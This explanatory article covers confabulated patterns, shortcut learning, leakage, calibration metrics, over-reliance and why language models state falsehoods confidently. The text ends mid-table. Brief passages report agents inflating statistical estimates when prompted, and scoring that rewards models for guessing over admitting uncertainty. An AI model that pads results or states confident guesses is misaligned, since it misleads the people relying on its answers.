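# Confabulated patterns and overconfident outputs from predictive models, and why they mislead human decision-makers

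## What are confabulated patterns and overconfident outputs?

A predictive model is a system fitted to data that returns a label, score or text for each new input. Examples include image classifiers, medical risk scores and the language models behind chatbots. These models can learn patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere, and they can return a false answer as confidently as a true one. People who act on the answers often have no independent way to tell which are false.

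In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. They also trained a separate network only to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of the test images from the two largest sources, partly because it detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of one source's images and 1.2% of the other's, so a pneumonia classifier can do well on the pooled images just by identifying the hospital system. The classifier trained on both sources performed worse on images from a third.

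In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The disagreement between the answers is good evidence that none of them came from a stored fact, but a user who asks once sees a single precise date with no sign that it is a guess.

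### Why a model has an output for everything

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081. To fit the model, developers run training examples through the formula, compare each output with the known answer, and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. They then repeatedly make small changes to the parameters to lower the loss. They use a second portion of the data to choose settings and decide when to stop, and a third, the test set, to estimate performance on unseen cases. Zech and colleagues split their patients 70/10/20 among these three sets. The estimate applies to a new hospital only to the extent that its images resemble those in the test set.

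Language models learn from text by the same kind of adjustment. The known answer is typically the next word, or piece of a word, in a document. Developers then refine the fitted model, often to make its answers more accurate.

This procedure doesn't train a model to withhold an answer. The last step of a yes-or-no classifier takes a sum z and computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever z is. The pneumonia network will therefore return a probability of pneumonia even for a photograph of a speedboat. The hospital-naming network had three possible answers with shares that always added up to one, so it would have to classify an X-ray from a fourth hospital as some mixture of the three. A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts and generates an answer by sampling from them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model that gives every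 string of text some positive probability will sometimes produce a false one. "I don't know" is one of the possible strings, but the model also assigns probability to all the dates it could give instead.

Developers therefore have to design systems to abstain. They can set a confidence threshold below which a classifier returns no label, and they can train or instruct a language model to decline to answer, though the instruction failed in the birthday case. Abstention is also easy to overdo. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, but it is useless.

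### Confabulation, hallucination, spurious correlation, overconfidence

Confabulation means producing a plausible but unfounded pattern, fact or explanation without intending to deceive. The idea comes from neurology. Between 1887 and 1891, Sergei Korsakow described "pseudo-reminiscences" in patients with alcohol-related memory loss, according to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) reports a similar modern patient who said he had been in hospital for two days when he had been there for about ten weeks.

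Philosophers and psychologists have since extended the term to healthy people who explain their choices with reasons that played no part in them. Bortolotti (2017) argues in *Stranger than Fiction* that the defining fault of confabulation is a lack of grounding. This usually leads to false claims, but a person without access to the evidence may still be right by accident. Similarly, if DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right day in autumn, its answer would have been just as unfounded. Sincere belief is the part of the human concept that transfers badly to models. Bortolotti's confabulators believe what they say, but we can apply the word to a model without deciding whether it believes anything.

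AI researchers don't use these terms consistently. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and treats "hallucination" as a colloquial name for it. It also notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software, though "confabulation" arguably does too. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood from a language model.

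In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulations" to mean the subset of hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib may give the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. A popular misconception that a model learned from its training data and repeats on every run is not a confabulation in this sense. Repeating the question can therefore expose confabulations, but not these consistent errors.

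A spurious correlation is an association that helps prediction in the training data but fails when conditions change, because it does not reflect what the model is meant to detect. The link between hospital and pneumonia was real in the pooled X-rays. It becomes a shortcut when a model uses it in place of the intended cue, and a confabulated pattern when it appears in the output as a finding about the patient's lungs.

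A model is overconfident when its average confidence across a set of answers exceeds its average accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to state their confidence as a number. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show overconfidence, since even a model whose confidence perfectly matches its accuracy will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%.

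The confidence expressed in a model's output, in words or figures, can differ from the probabilities the model computes internally. Users often see neither and have only the tone of the response to go by. NIST warns that when people believe false content, it is often because the response sounds confident.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination make a confidence figure useful. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level.

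Equally accurate models can report very different levels of confidence. In an invented example, three models answer the same 200 multiple-choice questions, and each gets 140 right. Flat-90 assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and Flat-70 assigns 70%. Split assigns 95% to 100 of its answers, of which 95 are right, and 45% to the other 100, of which 45 are right.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
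|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-90 | 70% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Flat-70 | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Split | 70% | 70% | 0.148 | 0 | 0.80 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

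ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

All of Flat-90's answers fall into one bin, with a gap of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Flat-70 and Split have no gap in any bin. The formula drops the sign of the gap, so an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.20. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately.

A reliability diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. Flat-90 appears as one point at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, well below the line. Flat-70 has one point on the line, and Split has two.

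Flat-70 and Split have the same ECE, yet Split is more useful. Their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) differs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. Every pair is a tie for Flat-90 and Flat-70, so both score 0.5. Split has 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 95 × 55 = 5,225 of them, and 2,950 are ties, so the AUROC is (5,225 + 1,475) / 8,400, or about 0.80.

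AUROC in turn is blind to the level. Halve every one of Split's confidence figures and it stays at 0.80, while ECE jumps from 0 to 0.35. (Medical papers mostly use the same statistic for a different comparison, namely how often a classifier scores a diseased patient above a healthy one.)

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

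Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. Flat-90, which assigns 90% confidence to every answer, scores 0.01 on each of its 140 right answers and 0.81 on each of its 60 wrong ones, for an average of 0.25. A model that assigned 50% to every answer would get the same score, so Flat-90's overconfidence cancels any advantage its 70% accuracy might have given it.

The three scores can also be broken into parts. Any model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, as Flat-70 does. Flat-90's score is 0.04 higher than Flat-70's, which is the square of its 0.2 calibration gap. Split's score is 0.0625 lower than Flat-70's because it sorts its answers into a group well above 70% accuracy and a group well below it.

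Discrimination also makes abstention useful. If Split declines to answer whenever its confidence is under 50%, it answers 100 questions with 95% accuracy. No threshold improves the accuracy of Flat-90 or Flat-70, because they can only answer every question or none. Farquhar and colleagues test their uncertainty measure this way, by having models refuse the questions with the highest uncertainty and checking accuracy on the rest.

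### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Whether any of this helps depends on what the user does with the output. The possibilities form a small table.

| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance (which some researchers call misuse) is following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance (disuse) is rejecting it when it is right. One proposed cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Agreement with a model does not prove reliance, because the user might have reached the same answer alone, so some experiments record the user's initial answer before showing the model's.

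Reducing over-reliance can leave a user with fewer right answers. Suppose a user would get 120 of the 200 questions right alone and 140 by following all of Flat-70's answers. If a stern warning leads the user to reject every output, over-reliance falls to zero, but the user gets 20 fewer questions right than by following them all.

A stronger user, right on 160 alone, faces the opposite problem. If this user takes the stated confidence at face value and follows any output marked above 80%, Flat-90 drags the score down to 140, while Flat-70 leaves it at 160. With Split the user follows the 95% answers and ignores the others, for a total of 95 + 80 = 175. (This assumes that the user does equally well on both halves of the questions, which is generous, since questions that are hard for a model may be hard for people too.)

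*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in real users. In the experiment, 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

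| AI's average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 |

The group that followed the AI least also gained the least from it, slightly less than the group with the overconfident version. Most participants in the 60% and 80% groups did not notice anything wrong with the numbers.

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on each practice question. Roughly three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, compared with little more than a quarter before. Participants misused the overconfident AI less, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its correct suggestions. Their final accuracy did not significantly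 improve.

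## How does a predictive model learn a pattern that does not hold?

A pattern can fit every training example and still fail on the next case. It may be a coincidence (a chance pattern). It may be a real association that depends on where the data came from (a shortcut), or it may rest on an input that already contains the answer (leakage). Sometimes a better pattern fits the data equally well, and the test scores don't show which one the model uses (underspecification). These problems often occur together, but each needs a different check.

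### Chance patterns

Suppose a hospital has records of 10 patients, some of whom recovered. Each record also has 1,000 yes-or-no features set by coin flips, so none of them has anything to do with recovery. The chance that a given feature matches the outcome in all 10 patients is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 features does is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. A model can also use a feature that is the exact reverse of the outcome, which raises the chance of finding a perfect predictor in these records to about 86%.

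The matching feature has predicted all ten outcomes so far, but it will be right only half the time on new patients. With 20 patients, the chance that any of the 1,000 features matches every outcome falls to about 0.1%. It would take about a million features to raise that chance back to what it was with 10 patients.

Real models have far more freedom than this, because they combine features. A weighted sum of 1,000 coin-flip features can almost always reproduce any 10 outcomes exactly. Images supply even more inputs. Zech and colleagues shrank their chest X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, and each image still had 50,176 of them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* warns that convolutional neural networks, the usual type for images, can find associations in large datasets of purely random numbers. In the terms of *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), such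 a model mistakes sampling noise, the random variation in any sample, for a meaningful correlation.

A held-out test set catches most chance patterns. A coin-flip feature that fits the first 10 patients has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting 10 more. But this protection disappears if developers try 1,000 such features on the same test set and keep the best one, because the chance that at least one fits all 10 test patients is 62%.

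### Shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a held-out test, because the test set usually contains the same association as the training set. Researchers often compare this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes two well-known cases from image classification. One model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

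Here is an invented version of the wolf case, with 4,000 photographs in which the background agrees with the label 95% of the time:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Wolves** | 1,900 | 100 |
| **Dogs** | 100 | 1,900 |

A classifier that labels every snowy photograph "wolf" and every other photograph "dog" is right on 3,800 of 4,000 photographs, or 95%. It mislabels every dog in snow and every wolf without snow, but there are only 200 of these, so the high overall score hides the failure.

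Worst-group accuracy makes the failure visible. Divide the examples into groups by label and by cue, as in the table, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy_g

The snow classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A classifier that relies on the animal's shape and mislabels 5% of the photographs in every group also scores 95% overall, but its worst-group accuracy is 95%. To compute worst-group accuracy, someone has to know that snow matters and record whether each photograph contains it.

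### Why training favours the simpler cue

The animal's shape also predicts the label, so a network could learn the shape instead of a simpler cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a small network trained on an artificial task learns the simpler cue first.

An input in their task is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are equal. The third number, x₃, corresponds to the snow and equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

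The shortcut is easier to learn because x₃ is informative on its own. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label better than a coin flip, so the network has to combine them. From the start, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, gives the weights (parameters) on x₃ a steady push proportional to 1/2 − λ. The network's reliance on the XOR cue also grows, but x₃ has a large head start, which increases with the number of inputs. Soon the network outputs the value of x₃ on a typical example.

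The shortcut then suppresses learning of the correct cue. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where the margin γ measures how far the network's output lies on the correct side. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. Once x₃ gives most examples a large margin, they contribute almost nothing more to learning, although they also contain the XOR pattern. The exceptions still have a strong influence, but there may be too few of them to matter.

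LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, then as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR if x₃ were uninformative.

With more exceptions the outcome can change. In simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut still dominated when 10% of the examples were exceptions. At higher shares, some neurons began to pick up XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. For a single idealised neuron, the correct cue grows at the rate

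R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has levelled off. R is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the correct cue grows three times more slowly in the second case.

The full proof covers only a two-layer network with one very strong shortcut. Earlier experiments suggest the tendency is broader. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. When the researchers scrambled all but the simplest feature, the networks' outputs stayed the same. The tendency appeared across several network designs and training methods.

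### What the X-ray studies found

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows how much a shortcut can raise a test score. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. For comparison, they built a trivial model that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images. It had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

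| Test set | AUROC of the network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network's AUROC is much lower within either training hospital, where recognising the hospital can't help. Its score in Indiana is no worse than those two scores, so the fall from 0.931 is probably due more to the inflated pooled score than to any special difficulty with the Indiana images. The Indiana score is also imprecise, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

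In a second experiment that gives more direct evidence, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on its own test set but not in Indiana.

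*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a stranger result from 2024, in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans. A knee doesn't show whether a patient eats beans, so the network must have used something else in the images that happened to correlate with diet. The pneumonia network's task was plausible, so without the results from the third hospital, its score would have looked like medical skill.

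Models trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays had the same problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found high accuracy on X-rays from sources in the training data but poor accuracy on those from new sources. They attribute the gap to the models relying on cues such as the type of X-ray machine and the patient's position.

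### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs or its test contain information about the answer that would be missing in real use. For example, a hospital might train a pneumonia risk score on complete patient records, including antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing pneumonia, so the score can use the prescription to predict the diagnosis. It will be very accurate on old records but inaccurate for patients who have just arrived.

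Medical images can also contain signs that a patient has already been diagnosed. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the shortcuts that models have used to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on drains identifies patients who already have a diagnosis. It may miss the patients who most need detection, because they have no drain yet.

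Images from the same patient can also end up in both the training and test data. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. Suppose developers put a random 70% of the images into the training set. If a test image comes from a patient with three other X-rays, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of those three is in the training set. A network could then do well on the test by recognising the patient's anatomy instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues avoided this for the NIH and Mount Sinai data by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. The Indiana data had no patient identifiers, and the pneumonia experiments used those images only for testing.

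Leakage can make a chance pattern look real. If a developer uses all the patients to pick the best of 1,000 coin-flip features and only then sets some patients aside as a test, the feature will tend to do well on that test because the same patients' data were used to select it.

### Underspecification

The snow classifier and the shape classifier both scored 95% on the 4,000 photographs, so a developer who compares only overall accuracy has no reason to choose one over the other. In a place where half the wolves and half the dogs stand on snow, the snow classifier would be right 50% of the time, while the shape classifier would still be right 95% of the time.

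The training task is underspecified in such a case, meaning that the data and the score do not determine which of several models is right. Ye and colleagues say that small datasets are especially prone to this, and that learning methods then tend to settle on the simplest pattern that fits. Developers may not notice that they have chosen one model over others. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce models that score equally on the test but behave differently on other data.

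Larger samples from the same source don't necessarily help. If every wolf in the source stands on snow, even a million photographs won't distinguish a classifier that recognizes wolves from one that recognizes snow. A small set of photographs of wolves without snow would, because the two classifiers would then give different answers.

### Do large models escape?

Large models train on far more data than the X-ray networks, which makes coincidences rarer but does not remove real associations. Shaib et al. (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models had learned spurious links between a sentence's syntax and its subject area. The affected models included the open models OLMo-2-7B and Llama-4-Maverick and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. SHORTKIT-ML notes that a shortcut in a large pretrained model can spread to every medical task that developers build on it.

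Language models can also report a pattern in data that a user has just given them. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to explain the regularity. All five explained every arithmetic series correctly. For the 100 random series, the researchers counted an answer as a success if the model called the series random or gave a rule that fitted the numbers.

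| Model | Success on random series |
|---|---|
| o3 | 52% |
| o4-mini | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% |

On average, the rule the model stated fit the five numbers in 26.8% of cases and contradicted them in the rest. Some rule fits any five numbers, but a user could have disproved these contradicted rules by checking them. The scoring has some error because the researchers used o3 to judge the answers.

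Ishikawa and colleagues attribute the result to a tendency to find order where there is none. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for "the regularity", which implies that there is one, and did not mention that a series might be random. But users may well ask a chatbot for the pattern in their data in the same way.

Models made similar errors with medical data. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used a psychological test of false beliefs about causes. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, each a list of 20 to 100 patients who did or did not take a treatment and did or did not recover. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment, for example 40 out of 100 in both groups, so the correct rating was always 0.

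| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings equal to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Invented diseases and treatments did not lower the ratings, so the models weren't simply repeating what they had learned about real drugs. Carro and colleagues note that language models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. That could explain a rating of 5, but hardly an average of 76. The researchers did not run the same test on people, and all three models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how current models would compare with a human analyst.

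Newer systems called agents can write and run statistical code, which should help with a comparison as simple as 40% against 40%, but they still make mistakes in choosing the analysis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives real scientific data and a question, chooses and runs a statistical test, then decides whether there is an effect. Current agents made subtle errors of inference even on these well-defined tasks.

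Agents also make it easy to try many analyses, which brings back the problem of the 1,000 features. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests on pure noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the real figure is usually lower. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that a user can search through such analyses and report the one that supports a preferred claim, and that the final report will not show the search. It also cites two studies in which agents inflated their estimates when explicitly prompted to, but a hint at the desired direction shifted the results only modestly.

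*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes using agents to try to refute hypotheses as well as produce them. This would catch a chance pattern if the agents tested it on new data, but not if they reran the analysis on the original data.

### Repairs

The best-known fixes require someone to identify the shortcut first. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to groups on which the model has had high loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

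DFR assumes that the network has already learned the correct cue but gives it too little weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar's work suggests that this is plausible when there are enough exceptions. Their simulated networks then contained both cues in separate groups of neurons, so a new last layer could favour the correct one. When there were very few exceptions, the correct cue had barely developed, so a new last layer had little to use.

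Other repairs target a concept, such as a watermark. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the concept, then retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network's answer changes. If a teacher, normally a human expert, sees that only an irrelevant detail has changed, the edited image is added to the training set with the original image's label.

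Delzer and Bender compared these methods under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, with little data and strong shortcuts. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had 8 training and 2 validation images. They trained one network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour. It reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equal-sized groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for five of the nine comparisons. "Two rare groups" means each label had its own rare exceptions, and "one rare group" means only one label did.

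| Task and shortcut | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (two rare groups) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling; watermark (two rare groups) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Cancer; slide colour (two rare groups) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Cancer; slide colour (one rare group) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
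| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, but none was reliable. CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine comparisons, but it lowered worst-group accuracy in one of the cancer tasks. Its lead also calls for some caution, because Bender helped develop the method and the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data. A hospital with a biased dataset would not have such a model, so a human expert would have to act as the teacher.

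The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had no spare images and reused training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so retraining had almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicle images, with 93 per group, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

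All these methods except CFKD need a group label for at least some images. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels automatically with a tool that clusters heat maps of the image regions behind each decision. The tool was consistently accurate only for the artificial squares. In the smiling task, only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

Choosing between repaired models was also hard. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and random guessing gets both images right a quarter of the time.

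Success on a published benchmark may not be enough reason to choose a method either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and they advise developers to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem. A simpler measure is to change the training settings. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that larger adjustments at each training step can make networks more robust to spurious correlations.

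Developers can also audit a finished model one concept at a time. *RoentMod* adds a single disease to a normal chest X-ray so that researchers can compare a model's predictions before and after. In existing X-ray models, including large pretrained ones, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. Such an audit covers only the concepts that someone thinks to test. In one of the cancer tasks, the clustering tool did not detect the difference in slide colour that Delzer and Bender had planned to study. It instead found a black bar across some images from one hospital, all of which showed healthy tissue.

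## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Nothing in a name predicts a birthday, so the model had no pattern to learn, not even a spurious one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such errors arise in the first stage of training and survive the later stages because most tests give more points for a guess than for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

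### Errors from the first stage of training

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit a model to a large body of text to produce a base model. In the second stage, post-training, they turn the base model into a chatbot or other product.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that predicts new text well will make some errors, even if its training data contain none. A model could avoid errors by outputting only "I don't know" or by only repeating documents from an error-free training set, but it would then be bad at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining.

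Their proof compares writing text with judging it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier sees one text and has to decide which set it belongs to. Half of the test cases are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. A base model can serve as the classifier: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model,

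err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is its misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid test. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training source.

The factor of two comes from the way the test mixes its cases. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the text at least that often. But the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors split half of the test equally. The text therefore contributes at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV.

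The model can also reject valid texts. If the rejected texts make up 30% of the training source, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model assigns about 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can account for very little of the 30%. Nearly all of it must go to errors.

For example, one person's birthday may be missing from the training data. Of the 365 possible statements about it, 364 are errors, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every statement, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. With δ at 0, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

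If the model instead always answers "I don't know", it never errs. The inequality still holds but no longer implies any errors. The model gives all its probability to a sentence that the source never uses about this person, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side is just below zero.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor close to 1, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. They show that this changes the training loss at a rate equal to δ. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, so the model would not yet be at a minimum.

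### Facts that appear once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and ties the error rate on such facts to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data.

Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays. Many repeat Einstein's, but 20 million are each the only statement of someone's birthday, perhaps from an obituary. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject no longer appears in the data. About 20% of further statements from the same source should therefore be about people the data do not cover, a calculation known as the Good–Turing estimate.

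A calibrated model assigns about 20% of its probability to birthdays of people it has no data on, and almost all of those dates will be wrong. A base model should therefore make errors in at least about 20% of birthday statements. Most country capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

The exact theorem has further correction terms. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it guarantees with at least 99% probability that

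err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr, the singleton rate, is the share of training examples that are the only one about their person. With sr at 20% and δ at 0, 100 million examples give a floor of 18.0%, and a million give 7.7%. With 100,000, the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the floor could not be much higher in general. They report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship.

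Some errors have other causes. Most books and articles appear in several places in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it processes chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Learned misconceptions, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also mentions, are not guesses.

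The bound explains why a base model produces falsehoods, but not why they sound confident. They do partly because the model imitates its training text, and an obituary, for example, states a date of birth without hedging. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A base model is unlikely to continue by saying it doesn't know, because writers seldom begin a sentence like that and then retract it.

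Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve this. A calibrated model would learn to give that answer about as often as it appears in the text, but would still assign the remaining probability to dates, including dates for people it has no data on.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training removes many of these errors, as intended, but argue that it leaves others because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Even at 1%, guessing scores better on average. A precise date also scores better than "sometime in autumn", even though the vaguer answer may be all the model can support.

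Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
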